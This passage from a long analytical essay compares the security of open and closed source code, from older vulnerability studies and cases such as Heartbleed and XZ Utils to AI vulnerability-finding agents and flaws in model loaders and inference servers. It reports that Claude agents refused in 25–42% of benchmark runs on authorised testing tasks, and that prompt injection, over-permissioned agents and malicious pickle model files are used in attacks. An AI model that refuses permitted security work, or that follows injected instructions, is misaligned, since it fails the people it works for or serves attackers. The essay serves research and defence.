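Severity seems a better basis for comparison, since one flaw that gives an attacker full control may matter more than ten minor ones. The typical severity score was 5.7 for the open packages and 6.8 for the closed ones, and the typical share of highly severe flaws was 30% for the open packages and 46% for the closed ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. If openness made no difference, gaps at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time for the score and 6% for the share. But a test on 17 packages can detect only large differences, so Schryen's result does not show that the two groups were equally secure.

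The patching data reflect differences between vendors more than differences between open and closed software. The median share of unpatched flaws was 17.6% for open packages and 30.4% for closed ones, but the closed packages ranged from 4% to 66%. Microsoft made six of the nine closed packages, so the closed median largely reflects one company's priorities. It patched nearly all the flaws in Office 2003 but left about two-thirds of those in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched, mostly the less severe ones. Apple, Oracle and IBM left few flaws unpatched. Schryen concluded that a vendor's policy determines how it patches, although he noted that no open package had a record as bad as Microsoft's worst.

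There appears to be no matched comparison of open and closed products from 2020 to 2026. The newest package Schryen studied came out in 2006, years before Microsoft began paying outsiders to report flaws, so even a clear result from his data might not apply to current software.

### Whether old code runs out of flaws

Open scrutiny achieves little if people can search for years without noticeably reducing the number of flaws left. In 12 of the 17 packages Schryen studied, published flaws accumulated at a steady rate. He took this as support for Rescorla's argument that the rate of discovery might stay constant for long periods.

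Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's claim on OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. The project's public repository records every change, so they could trace each flaw to the release that introduced it. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and found that 87 were already in the code at the start of that period.

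Half of those 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, in code that anyone could read and that the developers had already audited. The true median is probably longer, because some of the old flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended. The flaws persisted partly because much of the old code remained in use. At least 61% of the lines were unchanged after seven and a half years and 14 newer versions.

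Discovery did slow, however. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42, and people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period. The modeled rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as in Anderson's formula. A decline this slow may also explain why Schryen saw mostly steady rates, since most of his packages had been out for less than six years.

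Ozment and Schechter did not know how many people were searching for flaws, or how hard. Reports would also have fallen if researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD. Ozment and Schechter also counted some bundles of fixes as a single flaw, which may have exaggerated the decline. Because they had no closed system for comparison, they could show that finding and fixing flaws may deplete them in old code, but not that publishing the code sped this up.

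In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 onwards. They concluded that both products became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size as OpenBSD, but they lasted less time on average, perhaps because Firefox has many more developers. Both products are open, so openness cannot explain these differences.

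### How soon attackers use known flaws

Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied attacks instead of disclosures. He obtained two years of alerts from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks, generated by intrusion detection systems, which watch for signs of attack. He matched about 400 million alerts to entries in the National Vulnerability Database and classified each affected product as open or closed. According to *FOSS*, LinuxInsider's account of the paper he presented in 2010, attempts to exploit flaws in open-source products came about three days sooner than attempts on closed ones. The attempts on open-source products also had a penetration rate, a measure of how widely they spread, that was about 50% higher.

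Openness plausibly helps attackers. When an open project repairs a flaw, the change often appears in its public repository before most users can install it, and an attacker can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. Source code also makes it easier to write an attack that works. But Ransbotham also found that exploitation became more likely, and came sooner, once a detection signature, which describes what an attack looks like, was available. He suggested that attackers reverse-engineered the signatures, which can happen with closed products too.

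Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, doubted that the data supported the conclusion. He thought that one widely exploited flaw in the blogging software WordPress could skew the result. He also noted that Microsoft released its patches together once a month. An attacker needs only one working exploit from each batch, so the other flaws may go unused. Open projects usually release each fix when it is ready. This difference would make flaws in open software look more heavily exploited even if attackers had no preference for it. Aitel also objected that the study ignored attacks on flaws that defenders did not yet know about.

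Ransbotham said in LinuxInsider's *When It Comes to Security, Openness Isn't Always a Virtue* that many of the benefits of open code come from finding flaws before release, a stage his data did not cover. He thought the benefits of transparency far outweighed the disadvantage he had measured. The three-day disadvantage therefore applies to each known flaw. An open product could have it every time and still suffer fewer attacks overall if reviewers had removed enough flaws before release, but his study gives no estimate of how many they remove.

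### Two secret designs that failed once examined

Histories of single products can explain why a flaw lasted, which the statistics cannot. But these histories don't reliably show how often secrecy or scrutiny fails, because people mostly write about the failures.

Outsiders largely ignored the design of the bank PIN processors until 2000, though it was not a well-kept secret. Anderson notes that some manuals were available online. To check a PIN, some processors encrypt the account number and convert the result into decimal digits, using a table that the bank's computer supplies. In 2003 Mike Bond and Piotr Zieliński of Cambridge showed that a corrupt insider could supply altered tables and work out a four-digit PIN in about 15 guesses, instead of thousands.

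That February, Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting on weaknesses in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses at a trial. The researchers published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the technical report more than 110,000 times.

NXP was better at keeping the cipher in its MIFARE Classic card secret. People used the card to open office doors and pay fares on public transport, and by NXP's account it had about 85% of the market for contactless smart cards. The cipher, Crypto-1, existed only in hardware, and NXP kept it secret for 14 years.

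*Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, describes how the team recovered the cards' encryption algorithm. They dissolved cards in acetone, polished the chips down layer by layer, and photographed each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip had several thousand logic gates of only about 70 types. After the team identified an example of each type, software found the other copies. They traced the wiring in the part that did the encryption, and recorded exchanges between cards and readers to work out what the photographs could not show.

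The cipher turned out to be weak. Its 48-bit key was so short that 64 programmable chips could try every possibility in under 50 minutes. The card was also supposed to use a fresh random number in each exchange, but the number depended only on how long the card had been powered up. An attacker who controlled the timing could get the same number every time, because the circuit returned to a fixed state whenever it started. That reset served no purpose and took extra hardware, and outside reviewers would probably have caught the flaw. Price also contributed to the weak security, since cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much.

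*Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008) records that Karsten Nohl and two colleagues announced the first results on 28 December 2007. The Netherlands was planning a national ticketing system based on the card. Nohl reports in *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1* that an assessment for the Dutch government, released on 29 February 2008, expected such systems to stay secure for about two more years.

A week later, Radboud University announced that its own researchers had found a serious vulnerability in the card. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes how they recovered the cipher without opening a chip, by using a device that cost about €40 to study how cards and readers communicate. Their best attack extracted a secret key from a reader in less than a second, after one or two attempts to log in, and it worked against London's Oyster card and the Dutch ticketing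 card.

As far as anyone knows, secrecy protected the card for 14 years and failed within ten weeks. Nohl (2008) told a security conference that obscurity adds security only in the short run, and that the lack of peer review hurts later. About 200 million of the cards were in use by then. The cipher was built into the hardware, so owners would have to replace the cards to get a better one.

### Two failures of open scrutiny

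OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. At the end of 2011, a contributor added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. The new code did not verify the length the sender claimed for the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the change but did not notice the missing check. The flaw, later known as Heartbleed, reached users in March 2012.

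Heartbleed lasted two years because hardly anyone was examining OpenSSL's code. The project had about one full-time developer and received roughly $2,000 a year in donations, although a large share of the world's web servers relied on it. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw by reading the source code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a testing tool. The two discoveries came within weeks of each other, which is hard to reconcile with Rescorla's assumption that people rarely rediscover the same flaw.

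OpenSSL published a fix for Heartbleed on 7 April 2014, and companies began to fund the project. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before, and they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. A count of published flaws would have made OpenSSL seem to get worse as its maintenance improved.

The flaw in XZ Utils, an open-source compression library, was deliberate. Lasse Collin maintained the library largely alone and without pay. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

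Someone who read only the source code in the public repository would have had little chance of noticing the malicious code. The attacker hid it in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was not in the repository, only in the release archives that Linux distributions use to build the library.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had no role in XZ Utils. While running performance tests in March 2024, he noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the library, worked out how the release archive differed from the repository, and published a warning on 29 March. The backdoored version had been out for five weeks and had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

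Freund's first clue was a delay he could also have noticed in a closed program. Openness helped with the next step, because he didn't need permission to compare the source code with what the distributions had shipped. The attacker had relied less on being able to read the code than on being able to join the project. Developers can publish their source code and still accept changes only from people they know.

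Keeping the source code secret does not prevent such attacks either. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds hid a backdoor in updates to its closed-source network management product, Orion. Customers began installing the updates in March. FireEye, a security company and a customer, discovered the backdoor in December while investigating a theft of its own tools.

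## How AI bug-finding tools change the protection that hidden code gives

A vendor that keeps its source code secret may still have to ship the compiled program, as SolarWinds did with Orion, and anyone with a copy can study it. Studying a compiled program used to take rare skill and a lot of time, which gave closed programs some protection. Language models can now do part of this work, but they can also search published source code for flaws. Whether they give open or closed code the advantage depends on which kind of search they speed up more, who runs them, and whether anyone fixes the flaws they find.

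### What compiling removes

Source code contains descriptive names, comments and declared data types. A compiler discards most of these when it translates the code into machine instructions. If the email assistant's agent code never checks who owns a mailbox, the compiled program doesn't either. But a reader of the source can search for a function with a name like "fetch_mailbox", while in the compiled program the same function may be one of thousands without a name.

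A disassembler lists a program's machine instructions in readable form. A decompiler tries to reconstruct code in something like the original language. Established decompilers such as Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency publishes, apply rules that experts wrote. According to *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), the code they produce is often hard to interpret and often won't run.

Language models can decompile code through a kind of translation. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes a model that first recovers a function's structure and then suggests names for its parts. On two standard sets of short programming problems, about 70% and 60% of its reconstructions ran correctly. General-purpose models can also decompile code, and three of them scored about 0.64 overall in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026), compared with 0.54 for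 Ghidra.

These scores don't measure how well anyone can find flaws. A reconstructed program can run and still lack the detail that made the original vulnerable. Vendors can also obfuscate a program (deliberately scramble its code) before release, which makes decompilation models much less accurate. Decompilation also doesn't help with code that stays on the vendor's servers. If the email assistant is a hosted service, an outsider has no compiled copy of its agent code and can only send it requests.

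### The same agents with and without source code

In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much source code helps AI agents attack Android apps. They tested five agents on 13 apps under two conditions. In one, the agents had only an obfuscated version of the file that users install. In the other, they also had the source code. The agents attacked each app through a malicious app on the same phone and, in 12 cases, also remotely from an ordinary user account. They had two two-hour attempts at each task.

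Automatic checks tested whether an attack had worked. For example, the home-automation app Home Assistant can unlock a front door when its owner's phone arrives home, so one check tested whether another app could fake the phone's location. One of the agents found a previously unreported way to do this. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Installation file only | With source code |
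|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 32% |
| All five | 28.8% | 32.8% |

The agents found 17 distinct flaws with the source code and 12 without it. They found seven only with the source and two only without it. Source code therefore helped, but the agents could find most of the flaws without it.

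The real advantage of having the source code may be larger. All 13 apps are open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training. The two Claude agents refused to continue in 25% and 42% of their runs, which could have hidden a benefit from the source. Three easy flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, so the success rates are weak evidence about flaws that are hard to find.

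*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on code whose source is secret. Each agent received a compiled component of Windows, a disassembler, a debugger and a test machine without internet access, and had to find flaws and prove each one by crashing the machine. Across all the experiments, the agents found 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had studied. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found the most flaws, at a cost of about $37 each, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $11 per flaw.

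GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws per run across 12 components when it had Ghidra and Microsoft's symbols, which are files that give the names of functions and data. It found 44 (37% fewer) without the symbols and 23 (67% fewer) without Ghidra. Each of these two setups was run only once, and the reduction from losing symbols could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 54%. Readable code clearly helps an agent, and a vendor that withholds symbols probably slows it down.

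The software around the model also affects how well it finds and proves flaws. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that found all 64 vulnerable functions in a set of Windows components and proved 67.5% of its cases by triggering a crash. Standard coding agents missed up to 15 of the functions and proved none.

The Windows results show that agents can cheaply find many flaws without source code, and the Android results show that having it gives a small advantage in fairly small programs. However, Kim and colleagues had no access to the Windows source, so they could not measure how much its secrecy still slows a search. The evidence therefore does not show that AI has removed the protection that compiled code gives.

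### Owners who scan their own code

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly. By late May these partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox, whose source code is public. Zhang and colleagues note that Mozilla had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025.

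Microsoft's MDASH system uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to examine proprietary code. FOSS Force's *Open source speeds up application development* reports that MDASH helped researchers find 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. Four were critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a computer remotely. Like other counts of flaws, the totals for MDASH and Firefox can't show which code was safer.

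The totals do not show how much of the improvement came from the newest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but notes that earlier models might have found the same flaws. The tools also raise false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the findings at Palo Alto Networks were wrong, although the rate fell as the company gave the model more information about its systems.

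An owner who scans secret code with these tools has the source, while an attacker has at most a compiled copy. AI can therefore strengthen the protection secrecy gives by multiplying the searching that only insiders can do, even as it reduces λ, Anderson's measure of how much closing the code slows everyone else. But closed code gets less outside help. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, while its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to examine it.

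### The backlog of repairs

The scans of open-source projects have produced far more reports than repairs. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the May figures.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
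| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Candidate flaws also queue for review before they are reported, and outside firms had reviewed only 17% of them by November.

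In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many already had too much work. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

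Some unpatched reports do not describe a real danger but still take time to assess. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) records that, of the first 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

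The data have other problems. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in November, against 629 on the dashboard. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Garrity's earlier *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared ratings of the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had given only 51.3% those ratings. Bruce Schneier also thought the figures looked odd and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic would not release the details.

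Both the dashboard and the ledger show that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, at least where volunteers do the fixing. Companies that scanned their own code with another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed mainly to the companies fixing their own code. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with about 100 a month the year before. Mozilla also quickly fixed its flaws in Firefox, which is open source. Paid staff seem to matter more than secret source code, although nobody outside Microsoft knows how many flaws it has found and not fixed.

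Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixed, even in closed software. Kim and colleagues built a tool that compares a Windows component before and after an update, finds the functions that changed, and uses a language model to identify the vulnerability the update fixed. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. The delay that Anderson thought could protect closed software in the short run is therefore shrinking.

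### Whether different models find the same flaws

An unpatched flaw known only to its finder does harm only if an attacker finds it too. Echo, a software supply-chain company, tested how often AI models find the same flaws. It had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three widely used open-source projects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that they produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives and issues that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 were each found by two models, and the other 100 were each found by only one.

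The three models made 143 discoveries: 100 that no other model shared, 40 that one other model shared, and 3 that both others shared. If an attacker uses one of these models and a defender picks one of the other two at random, the defender would find, on average, half of the 40 and all of the 3. That is 23 of the 143, or 16% of what the attacker finds. A defender who runs both other models would find 43, or 30%.

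Under Rescorla's inequality, if the chance of rediscovery is 16%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if the attacks that follow publication do less than about a fifth of the damage that secret exploitation would have done. But his probability covers rediscovery by any attacker over the whole life of the product, so it could be much higher than the overlap between two searches.

Echo has a commercial interest in showing that one model is not enough. Outsiders cannot check its count because it has not named the three projects. Some of the difference between the models may also be due to chance, since one model can report different flaws when it searches the same code twice.

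Other evidence suggests that overlap depends on how hard the flaws are to find. In the Android tests, all five agents found the same 4 of 19 flaws. In the Windows tests, by contrast, in 77 of the 110 cases where one model found a previously unknown flaw, another had already examined the same function and never reported a flaw in it.

People sometimes rediscover flaws that others have already found. The developers of the remote-login program OpenSSH have several times seen an AI tool identify a flaw and another researcher then find it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

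Software may also contain a very large number of flaws. An earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. The model produced 948 working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $1,279 each. During the ten days of the scan, other contributors patched more than 100 other such flaws. If there are this many flaws, finding and fixing a few hundred may barely slow an attacker, as in Anderson's example of a system with a million flaws.

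When different models find mostly different flaws, a scan with one model gives less assurance about either closed or open software. A closed vendor that has fixed everything one model found cannot assume that an attacker with another model will find nothing, so keeping its code secret may still give some protection. An open project can benefit from many outsiders who use different models, much as Linus's Law predicts, but attackers can use different models too. Maintainers also cannot safely delay a repair on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw.

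### The dispute over closing source code

Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026 after five years as an open project. *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet, 2026) argued that attacks used to require a skilled person with a lot of time, but AI can now scan a public codebase systematically. Pumfleet compared open source to handing attackers the plans of a vault. He complained that each AI security product finds different flaws, leaving companies unsure when their code is safe. The company still publishes Cal.diy, a version for hobbyists, but Pumfleet wrote that the production code had diverged from it, with major rewrites of the parts that handle logins and data.

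A day after the announcement, according to FOSS Force, Pumfleet said on LinkedIn that "Open source is dead." Huzaifa Ahmad, head of the security company Hex Security, supported him. Claw Times quotes Ahmad as saying that open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones, but gives no measurement for this. Zhang and colleagues found a far smaller difference, although they tested apps that attackers could download.

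Critics replied that closing the source doesn't by itself make a program more secure, that defenders can use AI too, and that AI can analyse compiled programs. The last objection is a good one when a vendor ships its program to customers, but much weaker for a hosted service, whose code stays on the company's servers. Cal.com therefore had more to gain from secrecy than a vendor of installed software, at least for the code it had rewritten. Attackers can still read the old code and look for flaws that survive in the new version.

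Cal.com's own record supports both sides. GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), published in January, describes a very serious flaw that let an attacker take over any user's account by supplying that user's email address. The flaw had been in the public code through many versions, but Cal.com had fixed it by the time of publication, and the entry recorded no exploitation.

The dispute became more urgent in October 2026, when a series of disclosures of critical flaws led people to speak of a "Black October". The disclosures included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a code-management platform whose own source is mostly public. PHP is an open-source programming language that many websites use. A few weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He considered GLM-5.3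 about as capable as Mythos, and more than a month after GLM-5.3's release he saw little public evidence of new harm.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by this view but said he was nervous about it. He wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change that the whole industry would have to make in how it works with software. He also stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have to set up such a page and get people to visit it.

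The October disclosures don't show that closing the source would have helped. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month in its mostly closed products. Attackers had also used few of the year's known flaws. By mid-November, the CVE Program had assigned about 95,000 identifiers in 2026, but only about 200 of those flaws were on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

One disclosure from that month does show a drawback of fixing code in public. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in how Linux handles network connections, which could let an attacker take full control of some servers without logging in. The kernel's developers published a four-line fix in mid-October. On 31 October, two major distributions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still preparing their updates. By then, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted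 the kind of connection involved and had seen scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw.

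## Flaws in the software that runs AI models

A trained model depends on ordinary code to load it, pass text to it and act on its output. As Zingg and colleagues point out, people write software for other people to read and edit, and anyone with the source can easily rebuild the program and check that the result matches. The arguments about secrecy and scrutiny therefore apply to this code much as they apply to OpenSSL or Windows.

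Besides its agent code, the email assistant depends on three other kinds of program. Developers use a training framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, to build a model, train it and save it to a file. A file loader, usually part of the same framework, reads that file back into memory. The serving software, also called an inference server (vLLM and SGLang are open-source examples), often handles many users at once and can run across several machines. A flaw in the loader or the server can give an attacker control of the whole machine, including the model's weights and every user's messages.

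Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 security advisories mentioning LLM-related components, which the code-hosting site GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They found no new kind of coding error, and the most common errors were old ones, such as letting outside text run as code (24 advisories) or as a command (22), and unpacking untrusted data unsafely (22).

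Two members of the team then read a random sample of 100 advisories to see how an attacker would reach each error. Prompt injection played a part in 18% of the advisories, and an agent with too much autonomy or too many permissions played a part in 20%. The standard labels record the coding error but not the model's part in the attack. A developer can often fix such an error without changing how the model responds to injected instructions. GitHub's advisories cover open-source packages, so they cannot show whether closed agent programs contain fewer such errors.

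### Model files that can run code

Most people who use a model download one that somebody else trained. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosts more than two million models. The download is usually a file that a framework loads, rather than source code the user could read first (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026).

Many model files use pickle, the standard way to save objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is in effect a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object. Its instructions can call functions from any library on the computer. Frameworks use this ability to rebuild complicated objects, but whoever made the file chooses the functions. An attacker can therefore make a file that runs operating-system commands while it loads, before the model has processed any input.

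SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, prevents this attack by storing only the weights. The loader copies numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. The user still needs code that defines the model's structure, and that code can be malicious if it comes from an untrustworthy source. A safe format also does not protect against poisoned weights, which are a flaw in learned behaviour. PyTorch offers a restricted loader that reads pickle files but permits only a short list of approved functions. It has been the default since November 2024.

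*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) surveyed the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file in March 2025. Repositories that offered a model only as pickle together had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their own models will load.

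Estimates of how many files are dangerous vary with the definition. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the security company Protect AI, which had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face by April 2025 and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Most of these may be harmless. Hugging Face's own scanner, for example, warns about a popular language-analysis model that Kellas and colleagues checked by hand and found benign. Researchers who monitored the site for three months found 91 malicious models. Known malicious uploads have stolen credentials or given an attacker remote control of the machine.

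These scanners check for functions on a blocklist, so they miss attacks that use unlisted functions. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious files that evaded two leading scanners. Their tool, PickleBall, analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies the functions a legitimate model needs, and blocks all others. In tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and stopped all 84 malicious ones. Here, published source code helps defenders even if no volunteer reads it. If the library were closed, only its vendor could run this analysis.

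### A clean record before anyone looked

Keras, an open-source framework for neural networks, stores a model's structure as a text description instead of as pickle. Its "safe mode" setting is meant to stop a model file from running code. Before 2025, the CVE catalogue listed no vulnerabilities in safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues then studied the source code and found three ways to bypass it.

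The loader would import almost any function that the description named as part of the model, so loading a file in a format meant for data could still start a program. Keras responded by restricting imports to trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then found that an attacker could use functions inside Keras itself to switch safe mode off. A researcher at the security company JFrog independently reported part of the same problem. Safe mode also had no effect on an older file format that Keras still accepted, and users got no warning.

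Google's security team, which coordinates reports for Keras, declined to have the third flaw fixed because it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to count as a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it anyway. Digregorio and colleagues found three more flaws in Skops, a library for sharing a different family of models, and showed that files exploiting the new flaws could get past Hugging Face's scanners.

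All this code had been public, and the developers had advertised its security. The CVE record was therefore probably empty because few people had looked for flaws. The empty record may also have misled users, since a survey by Digregorio and colleagues found that labels such as "safe" strongly influenced practitioners' judgments of how secure a loading method was.

### One error in six inference servers

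In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, examined Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for running its Llama models. Large models often run as several processes that send each other messages. Llama Stack received these messages through a function in pyzmq, a widely used messaging library, that unpacks whatever arrives as pickle data, a Python format that can run code when unpacked. This is acceptable between programs that trust each other, but Llama Stack did not check who sent the messages, so anyone who could reach the connection over a network could run code on the server.

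Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* records that the company reported the flaw on 29 September 2024 and that Meta released a fix on 10 October. Meta rated the severity 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3. The maintainer of the pyzmq library agreed that the function was unsafe with untrusted data, but considered its use on an open connection Meta's mistake. The library's documentation now includes a clear warning.

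Oligo Security then looked for the same pattern in other inference servers. Its *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, reports five more that had it. The source code shows that the pattern spread partly through copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both projects. The Hacker News (2025) traced the whole series back to Meta's framework, but Oligo documents copying only among vLLM, SGLang and Modular. Meta and NVIDIA may have made the same mistake independently, since the same shortcut is available to anyone who uses pyzmq.

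| Project | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a data-only format | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left the old engine unrepaired; the new default engine is unaffected | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on where messages come from | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with a data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes | As of November 2025 |
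| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix | As of November 2025 |

Meta fixed the flaw 11 days after Oligo reported it. Oligo's timeline doesn't show when it told the other projects, so their speed is unknown. Oligo lists vLLM's flaw as fixed, but according to *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine because the change would have been too invasive. They had already turned that engine off by default, and the flaw affected only certain installations that spread a model across several machines. They advised anyone still using such a setup to keep it on a secure network.

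In March 2026 Orca Security, another security company, published three more flaws in SGLang, which it had found while auditing software for serving language models. Two let an attacker run code by sending SGLang a pickle message, and the third was in a tool for replaying crash records. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, recorded in April that version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

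In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described three further flaws that had no patch. CERT/CC had notified the maintainers more than six weeks earlier and received no reply. In mid-July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another flaw, which the maintainers had again neither patched nor replied about. Two weeks later CERT/CC listed six more. In one of these, SGLang could fall back on PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loader when loading model weights from Hugging Face.

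These four notes cover 13 flaws, eight of which involve unsafe unpacking of pickle or similar data. By July the maintainers had begun to replace pickle with a data-only format, but the default setting still used pickle. Outsiders had repeatedly found the flaws, as Linus's Law predicts, but prompt repairs did not follow. According to Oligo, SGLang's GitHub page named xAI, NVIDIA, LinkedIn and Microsoft Azure among the organisations using it. Unlike customers of a closed product, SGLang's users could read the code, change the default and repair their own copies.

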